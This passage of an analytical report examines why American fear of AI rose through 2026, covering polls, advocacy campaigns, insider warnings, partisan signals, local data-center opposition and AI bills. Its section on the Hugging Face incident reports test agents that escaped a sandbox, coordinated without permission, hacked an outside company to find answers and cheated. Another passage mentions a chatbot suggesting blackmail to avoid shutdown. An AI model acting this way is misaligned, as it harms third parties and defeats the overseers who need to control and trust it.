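OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two weeks later, 38% of Pew's respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, almost the same as the 37% a year earlier, when Pew had worded the question slightly differently. The share rose to 52% over the next seven months, as people tried the chatbot or heard about it. The open letter and the extinction statement also came out in those months, so ChatGPT may not account for the whole increase. But the letter and the statement were in the news only briefly, while ChatGPT remained in use and the unease persisted.

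ChatGPT explains fear of extinction less well, because that fear was falling as use of AI spread. But in an April 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Younger adults were also more worried and probably used AI more, so age may account for some of the gap. In the Rutgers survey three years later, 48% of daily users were worried about AI in general, about the same as the 50% of all adults.

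Films fit the timing even less well. *The Terminator* came out in 1984 and was as easy to watch in 2024, when fear of extinction was low, as in 2026, so its availability can't explain why the fear grew.

The film might still explain why the fear was already so common when pollsters began asking about it. People who have never read an argument about superintelligence know the image of machines hunting people, and a pollster's question may call it to mind. Even this is uncertain, because Americans aged 65 and older, who were adults when the film came out, were half as likely as those under 30 to be concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023.

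### Campaigns, books and videos

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that David Sacks blames the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. The timing does not fit his explanation for general unease about AI. Wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the previous decade persuading elite institutions, not the public, to take extinction seriously. The big push for a mass audience began around 2025, two years after Pew's figure jumped.

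That push relies on people who already have an audience. ControlAI, a nonprofit based in Britain, drew about 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, but 1.6 million on a single video it paid another creator to make. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program in California, required creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. In July 2026, nearly 60 creators moved into a converted hotel in Berkeley for a month-long bootcamp that MIRI partly funded. They could post about almost anything, but anyone who missed a day had to leave, according to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*.

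Creators learned which words attract viewers. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

Some campaigns hardly mention extinction. The Future of Life Institute's advertisements praise human hands and human work, and a mother whose son died by suicide speaks for the campaign about chatbots and children (Hardin 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). ControlAI focuses on extinction instead. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, who run it, write in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that they count it as a failure if their staff spend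 time on job losses or other AI worries. Irreplaceable, which began on 28 August 2026 with veterans of climate campaigns, wants to pause AI and put it under public control, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*.

The industry also pays to sway public opinion. Build American AI, an offshoot of the super PAC Leading the Future, planned to advertise for national rules in place of state ones, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group critical of the industry, quotes a WIRED report that a marketing agency was recruiting influencers to present China's progress in AI as a threat. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that over 80 influencers had probably been paid to promote industry-friendly articles, including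 attacks on "AI doomers", and that most did not disclose it.

The table also includes a video by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, about a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. The video's cost figures come from *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context*.

| Campaign and who pays | Money | Reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's advertisements and videos | Seeks $50 million a year | About 200 million US impressions, 14 collaborations with creators | Miotti and colleagues |
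| Future of Life Institute's grants to creators | Planned $100,000 a month | 30 projects | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Future of Life Institute's "Protect What's Human" | Up to $8 million | Began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina | Hardin |
| 80,000 Hours' "AI 2027" video | About $160,000, including staff time | 8.9 million views | *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context* |
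| Irreplaceable, donors undisclosed | $2,000 a week for paid organizers | Planned walkouts at more than 100 colleges | Protos |
| Build American AI, backed by the AI industry | $5,000 offered per TikTok video | No figure | Tech Oversight |

These numbers are small for a country of some 267 million adults. ControlAI's 200 million impressions, which include unpaid views, amount to less than one per adult. Miotti and colleagues think the average person has to see a message at least 7 to 10 times to remember it. At 7 to 10 views each, 200 million impressions would cover only 20 to 29 million people, or about a tenth of adults.

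People around the world watched the 80,000 Hours video, for about nine minutes on average. Its makers say they lack good data on who watches or whether the videos change anyone's behavior.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book is easier to test as a cause because it has a clear release date, 16 September 2025, according to MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025). It reached seventh and eighth place on two New York Times bestseller lists, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. But the fear had already recovered by June, and YouGov found about the same level of concern the following March, using slightly different wording. A large effect from the book, or from the October statement against superintelligence, would probably have shown up in the March poll.

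Campaigns may have mattered more indirectly. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that money spent on elite institutions created a supply of people who found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Some of the insiders who frightened the public in 2026 may have taken the danger seriously because of that earlier work. Campaigners were responding to public opinion as well as shaping it, since growing discontent with AI companies gave them an audience for their videos.

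### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI tests how well its models can break into computers so that it knows what safeguards they need. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how one such test went wrong. The agents worked in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet, and OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Each agent had to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible; OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them before the incident.

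Agents that got stuck began leaving messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. They got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. One agent noted in its reasoning that attacking an outside company was arguably unauthorized, but the intrusion continued. Most of the agents had already found their answers by cheating. They wrongly believed that the test would also check their method, so the extra hacking did not improve their scores.

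Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and admitted its part on 21 July. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident". An OpenAI team had seen signs of the agents' messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those signs were.

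OpenAI blames the attack largely on reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. In its account, the agents were trying to get test answers, not power over people. But they got around controls and worked together without permission, two things a dangerous superintelligence would need to do. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

The public's general view of AI didn't visibly change in response. In August, after the disclosure, Reuters/Ipsos found that 36% said AI had a negative impact. The figure rose to 39% in September, the highest since the pollster began asking in March, so there can't have been a bigger jump in July that faded. Fear of extinction is harder to judge because YouGov's two figures for 2026, from March and September, are based on differently worded questions. Many people may have understood what the incident meant only when Amodei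 and other insiders talked about it in September.

### Warnings from insiders

The heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement in May 2023. In YouGov's November poll, the share of Americans who feared human extinction from AI was three points lower than in April. The statement may have raised fear between the two polls, but the rise didn't last.

The warnings of September 2026 reached far more people. Coxon's post had more than 170 million views within about two weeks, according to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026). One person can account for many views, and many of the viewers were probably abroad. But most Americans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown, so they had heard something about the alarm.

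Miotti and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to action is that people haven't heard the danger explained in plain terms. September was a fair test of that idea, and general unease rose by at most a few points. Perhaps people who already disliked AI took the warning as confirmation, while the rest treated it like everything else they had heard about technology.

The warnings may have had a larger effect on fear of extinction in particular. Politico's 63% and Quinnipiac's 73% both come from polls taken after Coxon's resignation, but without an earlier poll that used the same questions, they are not evidence that this fear rose.

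### Signals from party leaders

Voters often take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust, and several polls fit that explanation. According to a Pew article reposted by prorevnews (2026), Republicans had been more concerned about AI than Democrats since 2021, but the share of Republicans who were concerned fell nine points from 2023, to 50% in June 2025. Concern among Democrats grew to 51%, while the national total held steady.

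Rutgers found that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By summer 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did, while the overall figure had barely moved from 46%. This reversal is more likely due to AI becoming associated with a Republican president who promotes it than to an alarming incident or a viral video, which should push both parties in roughly the same direction.

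Trump's enthusiasm for AI since returning to office may have started the partisan gap. The behavior of technology executives may also have contributed, since liberals may distrust a product whose makers support Trump. His "hoax" post can't have started the gap, because he wrote it six weeks after Rutgers finished interviewing, and Democrats were already more worried than Republicans about a technology ending humanity when YouGov asked in March.

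The theory fits fear of extinction less well. YouGov found that only liberals had grown more afraid since 2023, while conservatives had hardly changed. If conservatives had simply followed Trump, they should have become less afraid. Frightening events may have raised fear on both sides before Trump's reassurance brought it back down among conservatives, or conservatives may have ignored both. The right was also hearing warnings from Bannon and Beck about the technology that Trump was praising.

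Party matters less on some questions. CBS News found in mid-September that views on AI did not closely follow age or party. It also found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways. In Politico's poll that week, equal shares of people on the left and right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Politicians can also follow their voters, so Sanders's campaign for a ban may be partly a result of liberal fear.

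### How to tell the causes apart

In 2026 the possible causes happened almost together. OpenAI published its full account of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, and Irreplaceable began two days later. Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay, Trump's "hoax" post and the Pro-Human Assembly all came between 8 and 15 September. Comparing a poll from August with one from late September can show only their combined effect. A three-point rise might mean that the warnings added three points and nothing else had an effect, or that the warnings added six and Trump's post took away three.

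The causes also reinforced one another. Amodei might not have published his essay when he did if the Hugging Face attack had not happened, and fewer people might have heard of the attack if he had not published it. Even with perfect polls, it would make little sense to assign each a separate share of the growth in fear.

Researchers could learn more from an experiment that randomly gives people an account of the attack, an insider's warning, both or neither, and then asks how likely they think extinction is. Comparing the four groups would show whether the warning has more effect on people who have read about the attack. Other groups could read a statement from a leader of their own party. Hoes and Gilardi used random assignment in this way to study headlines. To see whether fear lasts, researchers would need to ask the same people again weeks later.

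Such a study would have to be large. If about 45% of people are afraid, researchers who want an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups need 2 × 0.45 × 0.55 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.05², or about 1,550 people, in each group. Most participants would also have heard the news already, so the experiment would measure the effect of being reminded of it more than the effect of hearing it for the first time.

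Existing survey data might help show whether the Hugging Face attack increased worry about AI. Rutgers interviewed 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August, and OpenAI admitted its part in the attack in the middle of that period. Researchers could compare people who answered before 21 July with those who answered afterwards. If the interviews were spread evenly, the margin of error on the difference would be about three percentage points, though people who answer a survey early may differ from those who answer late. Rutgers reported worry about AI in general, so the comparison would be weak evidence about fear of extinction.

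Campaigns are easier to test because they can start in different places at different times. The Future of Life Institute began its "Protect What's Human" advertisements in five states, so a pollster could have measured opinion there and in similar states before and after. Existing national polls are too small for this, because the five states have about 9% of the population. A poll of 1,100 people would include roughly 100 from those states, giving a margin of error of about ten points. A dedicated survey could sample enough people in each group of states, and the comparison would be stronger if the institute chose its next states at random.

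## Whether opposition to data centers comes from the same fear

The most forceful action Americans have taken on AI is voting against data centers. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Some observers think people are acting on a fear of AI in these fights, because towns can vote on data centers but not on superintelligence. Others think the fights are about electricity bills, water, noise and land, like older ones over landfills and power stations.

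If the votes against data centers come from fear of AI, they are a reason to slow AI down. If they come from concern about electricity bills, companies could end much of the opposition by paying for their own power lines, and go on training models as fast as before.

Even if people oppose data centers because of AI, they may be thinking of jobs, privacy or rich executives rather than extinction. There is fair evidence that dislike of AI adds to the opposition, but very little that fear of extinction does.

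Similar poll totals do not show that opposition to data centers and concern about extinction are the same fear. In September, 72% of voters told Quinnipiac they would oppose a new data center in their community, according to The Straits Times' *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour*, and 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Even if these opinions were unrelated, about 53% of people would hold both by chance (0.72 × 0.73). The news site Talking Points Memo (TPM) looked at the extinction and data center polls that month and called them "two distinct channels of opposition directed at the same thing". TPM did not test this impression, but a survey that ended in July supports much of it.

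### The Annenberg panel

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026, and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The respondents came from a probability-based panel, which avoids the main weakness of opt-in polls. Because 1,241 of them answered both times, a change in the results probably reflects a real change of mind.

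| Group | Oppose new data centers in their area: spring | Summer | Expect AI to affect the country negatively: spring | Summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 48.9% | 60.6% | 41.9% | 39.5% |
| Democrats | 57% | 69% | 45% | 41% |
| Independents | 51% | 53% | 42% | 46% |
| Republicans | 39% | 54% | 38% | 36% |
| Under 30 | 58% | 70% | 53% | 47% |
| 65 and older | 41% | 57% | 32% | 30% |

Among the 1,241 people who answered twice, opposition to local data centers rose by 12.5 points in four months (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1). Pessimism about AI fell by 1.4 points (−5.1 to +2.3), which could be chance. The figures in those ranges most favorable to the fear explanation are a 2.3-point rise in pessimism and a 9.0-point rise in opposition. Even then, the rise in pessimism could not account for the rise in opposition.

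A steady dislike of AI could still be the cause if people who already disliked it learned between March and June that data centers are used for it. If that were the usual explanation, though, opposition should have grown most among people who were already pessimistic about AI. It grew by 15 points among Republicans and 16 among people aged 65 and older, both less pessimistic than average. The figure for independents is too uncertain to help because it is based on only about 160 people.

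Fear also does not easily explain opposition among people who use AI a lot. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 29% of heavy users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. Yet 60% of heavy users opposed a local data center, almost the same as the 64% of non-users.

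The panel's question was about AI's effect on the United States over ten years, which may bring to mind jobs or schools, so a rise in fear of extinction might not show up in the answers. The second wave also ended two days before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack and seven weeks before Coxon resigned, so the panel can't show whether the alarm of September brought the two causes together. It does show that most Americans opposed local data centers before the alarm began.

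Older polls also suggest that opposition to data centers and fear of extinction have grown separately. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found that the share of voters opposed to data centers in their local area rose from 26% in March 2025 to 65% in April 2026. Over roughly the same period, YouGov's figure for concern about human extinction rose from 37% to 41%, with a slight change of wording. According to The Spokesman-Review, 69% of voters in Virginia, home to hundreds of data centers, were comfortable with a new one in their community in 2023. Unease about AI jumped across the country that year, but Virginians turned against data centers only later.

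### The reasons opponents give

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found in March 2026 that 71% of adults opposed a data center in their area, far more than the 53% who opposed a nuclear power plant. In April, Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned data centers' use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned traffic, crowding or a better use for the land, and a similar share mentioned higher bills and other costs. Most of the remaining objections were to AI itself.

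The survey respondents answered in their own words, so they were free to say that AI might kill everyone, but few can have done so. People sometimes give the reason that sounds most respectable, and at a zoning hearing it makes sense to talk about noise because the board can do something about it. Someone filling in a web survey has much less need to be tactical.

Electricity comes first when pollsters ask people to rank their worries. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) reports a California Institute of Technology survey of 2,187 people, conducted by YouGov in March. More than 45% picked electricity use as their main environmental concern about data centers, 27% picked water use, 12% groundwater contamination and 5% noise. AI was not a possible answer, since the question was about the environment. An early 2026 Politico poll let people choose between electricity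 and other concerns about AI. Asked what concerned them most as AI improves, 29% said higher electricity costs, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses (Draeger, 2026, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*).

The bills may matter less than these rankings suggest. In Gallup's March survey, people who worried about the environment were 26 points more likely to oppose a local data center than people who didn't, while the gap for worry about the supply and cost of energy was only 8 points. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, describes a November 2025 survey of 1,000 people that measured support for a data center alongside expectations about electricity prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Expected quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor. But "quality of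 life" is vague, and anyone who dislikes a project for any reason might say it would make life worse.

Some opponents object both to the environmental effects and costs of data centers and to what the computers do. Sharmin Hossain, who protested in Philadelphia in August, cited climate change, water and electricity costs, and the surveillance that data centers make possible (WHYY, *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says*, 2026). Her objection to surveillance has nothing to do with machines escaping control.

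### Changing the building or changing its purpose

Pollsters can learn more by changing one detail in their description of a data center and seeing whether support changes. Change Research told some of its 2,702 voters that data centers power technologies such as AI and told the others only that they store and process information. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) presents a poll of 2,007 adults that varied the data center's purpose. ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a think tank that wants more data centers. Its pollster was Public First, a London firm that also works for Politico. Climate Power (2026), a group that campaigns for clean energy, varied the source of the data center's electricity.

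| Poll | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change Research, April 2026 | Whether the description mentioned AI | 55% opposed building nationally with AI mentioned, 51% without |
| ITIF and Public First, August 2026 | Whether the centers would train AI models or serve banking, streaming and photo storage | 33% opposed for training AI, 24% for the other uses |
| Climate Power, February 2026 | Whether fossil fuels or clean energy would power them | Opponents ahead by 16 points with fossil fuels, supporters ahead by 25 with clean energy |
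| Politico, early 2026, reported by Draeger | Whether a local center would add to the respondent's monthly bill | 37% support with no increase mentioned, 23% if it added $5, 12% if it added $50 |

Money and the source of power changed opinion much more than AI did. The source of power doesn't affect how dangerous an AI model is, so a person whose main worry was extinction would have no reason to switch sides between Climate Power's two versions. However, each sponsor got the answer that suits its cause, and the polls asked different people at different times, so the effect sizes are only roughly comparable.

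The effect in the Change Research test was small, barely exceeding a margin of about four points, but this doesn't prove that AI is irrelevant, because most voters may already assume that a data center is for AI. The ITIF poll is better evidence that AI itself puts some people off. In that poll, 29% opposed office space for an American company's new AI laboratory, while 24% opposed data centers for banking and streaming. An office uses little water or power, so the objection must mostly be to the laboratory's work. Seb Wride of Public First concluded that opposition to data centers reflects "growing concern about AI in general" as well as worries about resources.

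Researchers who compared data centers with other facilities disagree about whether people judge them differently. On the Salata Institute's scale, where 0 is strong opposition and 1 is strong support, data centers scored 0.51, between petrochemical plants at 0.37 and car factories at 0.57. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed that survey, thinks people judge data centers as they judge any big industrial project. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute ran a randomized experiment comparing data centers with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three facilities, but that with data centers they are "passing judgment on the AI industry at large".

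Both could be right, because opinion moved so much between November 2025 and the summer of 2026. Ansolabehere's survey also didn't let respondents say that they objected to data centers because of AI. The Virginia result is the strongest evidence that opposition to data centers is linked to attitudes toward AI, but people can judge an industry by its wealth, its secrecy or the jobs it may destroy without fearing extinction.

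Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, found in May that only 8% of opponents knew of a data center near their home. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) takes this as a sign that the buildings have become a stand-in for anger about AI. That may be true, but people can also have practical reasons to oppose data centers without one nearby. A data center 100 miles away can raise a household's electricity bill, and people usually oppose a landfill before it is built. *Texans' Opposition to Data Centers Aligns with Their Ambivalence Toward AI* (Henson, 2026) reports that 62% of rural Texas voters opposed a local data center and 55% expected AI to hurt the economy, compared with 45% and 36% of urban voters. This suggests a connection, but the pattern could also arise because rural Texans both live where companies want to build and are gloomier about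 the economy. The poll did not ask why people were opposed.

### The votes of 3 November

Ballotpedia, which tracks elections, and CNBC both counted 41 local measures on data centers, and CNBC found them in 10 states. The Straits Times cites a consulting firm that counted at least 45. According to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that favored them. The 27 were:

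- five complete bans, in California, Florida and Ohio
- twelve partial bans, some of them only on large data centers
- three six-month moratoriums, all in Maine
- two zoning rules and two requirements for voters to approve certain projects
- two non-binding statements of opposition
- one rule that developers seeking tax breaks must give the community financial guarantees

The detailed measures dealt with resources and money. In Grove City, Ohio, the public must now vote on any development that exceeds 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power or half a million gallons of water a day, a rule that could also apply to a bottling plant. A complete ban is harder to interpret, since people afraid of either superintelligence or noise would vote for it.

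The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people. Voters there rejected, by 325 to 105, a plan to require an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the town approved a large project (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The plan would not have covered the data center that Applied Digital was already building, and the mayor, who opposed the plan, denied that the vote was a referendum on data centers. A councilman told The Straits Times that if the plan had passed, the company might have taken its site out of the town, along with the tax revenue. Even the plan's organizer said that, given the wording on the ballot, he "would've voted no". Harwood's voters may have been protecting the town's budget, as voters elsewhere were protecting their water.

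### Pausing models and construction together

Sanders has called for a pause on both advanced AI models and data center construction. Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* covers a December 2025 interview in which he warned about the growth of AI and its infrastructure, chiefly because of lost jobs. He added that the fear of AI running the world was "not quite so outrageous a concept". Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman, introduced the House version of an AI Data Center Moratorium Act. Third Way, a center-left think tank, cites the bill in a July memo on public opinion.

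William Lawrence, the Democratic nominee for a House seat in Michigan, also linked the two causes. He won his primary partly by speaking to voters' worries about data centers. After Coxon resigned, he called for "a pause on the development of AI models and data center construction", Common Dreams reports. He argued that even a 5% chance of an engineered plague, an entrenched dictatorship or a rogue AI wrecking the economy was too high, and that companies in an arms race would not slow down unless the federal government made them.

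One practical argument for slowing AI by blocking data centers is that officials can do so without defining superintelligence or looking inside a model. Training a leading model takes a large data center, which needs land, permits and a power line, and officials can refuse any of these.

How much a freeze on construction would slow AI depends on how much of its progress comes from more computing power. Suppose that companies triple their computing power every year and that better methods also triple what they can do with it, which is the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite. Effective computing power then grows ninefold each year. If construction stopped and nobody fitted more chips into existing buildings, better methods would still triple it each year, so AI would keep improving, but a year's progress would take two years.

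A local ban does much less, because the developer can build elsewhere. More than 530 counties and towns had restricted or banned data centers by August, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026), and the National Security Institute estimates that public opposition has stalled or blocked projects worth more than $100 billion. Clark and colleagues note that companies are moving into new markets, including Utah, which approved the largest data center yet in May.

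A statewide moratorium would be harder to avoid. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a data center on the site of a closed mill in Jay. New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centers by August. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, wants a moratorium on projects until the state writes fuller rules.

### The case against joining them

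A freeze on data center construction would be a blunt way to prevent extinction. It would block data centers that store bank records and photographs, while companies could keep training models in existing ones. It would also do nothing about construction abroad, and Speaker Johnson's objection to a moratorium on AI is similar. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead.

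Kimball (2026), in *New AI Model Shows How a Data Center Moratorium Puts Every American*, cites the danger of AI but reaches the opposite conclusion from Sanders. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of severe flaws in major software, so Kimball wants more American data centers to find and repair such flaws before an enemy exploits them. Like Clayton's case for American leadership, this argument addresses misuse better than loss of control.

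Many opponents of data centers don't believe AI is powerful. The Climate and Community Institute, a left-leaning research group, describes the urgency of the AI race as "industry-led hype". Someone who believes this has little reason to fear superintelligence and might resent a campaign that makes the companies' products sound powerful.

Companies could also buy off part of a joint movement. The National Security Institute asked more than 3,200 adults what price they would accept to support a data center. A resident who wants lower bills and quiet nights might be won over this way, but no payment would satisfy someone who expects the building to help kill everyone. If the movement depends mainly on people who would accept payment, it may shrink as soon as companies start paying.

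Extinction campaigners still have a strong motive to join forces with data center opponents, because doing so could win votes. Data centers were crucial to the choice of 23% of midterm voters, while hardly anyone in The Argument's poll both expected extinction and ranked AI among their top issues. The campaigners may not need the alliance to get people to agree with them, though. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found that 68% of likely voters, including 63% of Republicans, supported Sanders and Casar's plan to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, Common Dreams reports. In Milltown's poll, 49% backed a moratorium on new data centers and 16% opposed one, with the rest undecided or neutral. A joint campaign could add some urgency to the extinction cause, but it might also lose people who want both safe AI and a new data center.

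### The Ratepayer Protection Act

A utility that builds lines and substations for a data center normally recovers the cost from its customers. If it spent $1 billion and a million households paid half of that over 20 years, each would pay $25 a year, or about $2 a month, before interest. In response to electricity bills, Congress took up the Ratepayer Protection Act, which was meant to put such costs on the data center instead. Tom's Hardware's *US Senate kills bill that could potentially shield Americans from skyrocketing power* traces the act to a pledge of the same name by Trump and explains that it was weak because state regulators would only have had to *consider* making large users pay.

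The House passed the data center energy bill by 417 votes to 3 on 16 September, the day after the Pro-Human Assembly. On 17 September, Jon Husted, the Ohio Republican who led the effort in the Senate, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans from data center energy* reports that Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, objected and offered his own bill, which Ohio's other Republican senator blocked.

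On 30 September the act got 57 votes in the Senate, three short of the 60 it needed to advance. According to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*, four Democrats voted for it, and the party's leader, Chuck Schumer, called it a "toothless messaging bill". Both parties had the election in mind. The Senate Republicans' campaign committee had warned that data centers were the "anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Polling from the Rainey Center, a policy group, suggests that voters wanted something firmer, since only 15% thought the voluntary commitment on costs was enough.

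In November the Senate passed a broader bill by 62 votes to 33. TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* (2026) reports that the bill would have the federal energy regulator set financial protections so that data centers needing more than 20 megawatts pay more of the cost of supplying them. The bill would also speed up approval of new energy projects. The House had not yet acted on it.

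Neither bill addresses loss of control. A data center that pays all of its power costs can train a superintelligence just as well as one that doesn't, and faster approval of power projects might even help companies build sooner. These bills would be a strange response if fear of extinction were the main cause of the opposition. Nearly every member of the House evidently thought that their voters were worried about electricity bills.

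### A survey that could settle the question

Annenberg is well placed to find out, because it could question the same 1,241 people a third time and add a question about how likely they think human extinction from AI is. It could also reanalyze the answers it already has. Its published tables divide opponents of data centers by party, age and use of AI, but not by what they expect AI to do to the country. If the people who became more pessimistic between March and July were also the ones who turned against data centers, that would be evidence of a link that the totals don't show.

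An experiment would separate the causes better. Researchers could describe a proposed local data center to participants, randomly varying whether it will train the most advanced AI models or store bank records, and whether residents' bills will rise by $5 a month or the developer has guaranteed no increase. They would ask the same people about extinction, jobs and privacy a week earlier, so that one set of questions didn't influence answers to the other.

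Reliably detecting a five-point effect would take nearly 1,600 people in each group being compared. Every respondent would count in both comparisons, so about 3,100 people would be enough to detect the two main effects. Testing whether the effect of AI training is stronger among people who expect extinction would take several times as many, because they are a minority.

If the guarantee on bills removed most of the opposition regardless of what the computers were for, the local explanation would be right. If people still objected to data centers for training AI after the guarantee, their answers from the week before would show whether extinction, jobs or privacy was the likelier reason. Sanders's case for treating the two causes as one would be strongest if the people who expected extinction were the least likely to be won over by cheaper electricity.

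## What Congress and the states have done

Nearly all Americans want some rules for AI. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails, including 74% who called it very important, and 86% would make companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the October Associated Press-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults gave high importance to keeping AI under human control, and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Few thought either party would handle it better.

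Legislators can't tell from these answers which law to write. Someone who wants independent safety standards might be satisfied with a yearly audit or might want a ban on superintelligence, and legislators have proposed both. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on catastrophic AI risk. California, New York and Illinois had each passed one, and much of the argument in Washington was about whether to override the state laws.

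### The fight over state laws

A federal law preempts state laws on the same subject when it overrides them. Supporters of preemption say companies should not have to follow a different set of rules in every state. Opponents reply that Congress has no rules of its own to replace the state laws.

In 2025 Republicans tried to use Trump's main tax and spending bill to freeze state regulation of AI for ten years. Amodei opposed the freeze in a New York Times essay and asked for federal transparency rules instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the freeze from the bill.

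Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order that directed federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding grants from states that kept them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said that "an executive order can't block states". Newsom and Bannon also attacked the order. The Justice Department set up a task force in January to bring lawsuits, but the Commerce Department's list of laws to challenge stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

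In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page compromise draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, states would lose the power to regulate how companies build AI models, but they could still regulate how people use them. In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and admit licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

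Industry, labor and civil society groups objected to the draft, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes. One safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. People worried about extinction had a particular reason to object, because the danger comes from how companies build a superintelligence, and the draft would stop states from regulating that.

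### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party. Two days earlier, OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, but the June draft already contained most of the same ideas, so the attack can't have prompted the bill.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped someone with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The bill therefore covers misuse and loss of control, and includes extinction only as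 the largest of many possible disasters.

A company's duties would grow with its size, as set out in Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Developer | Who counts | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
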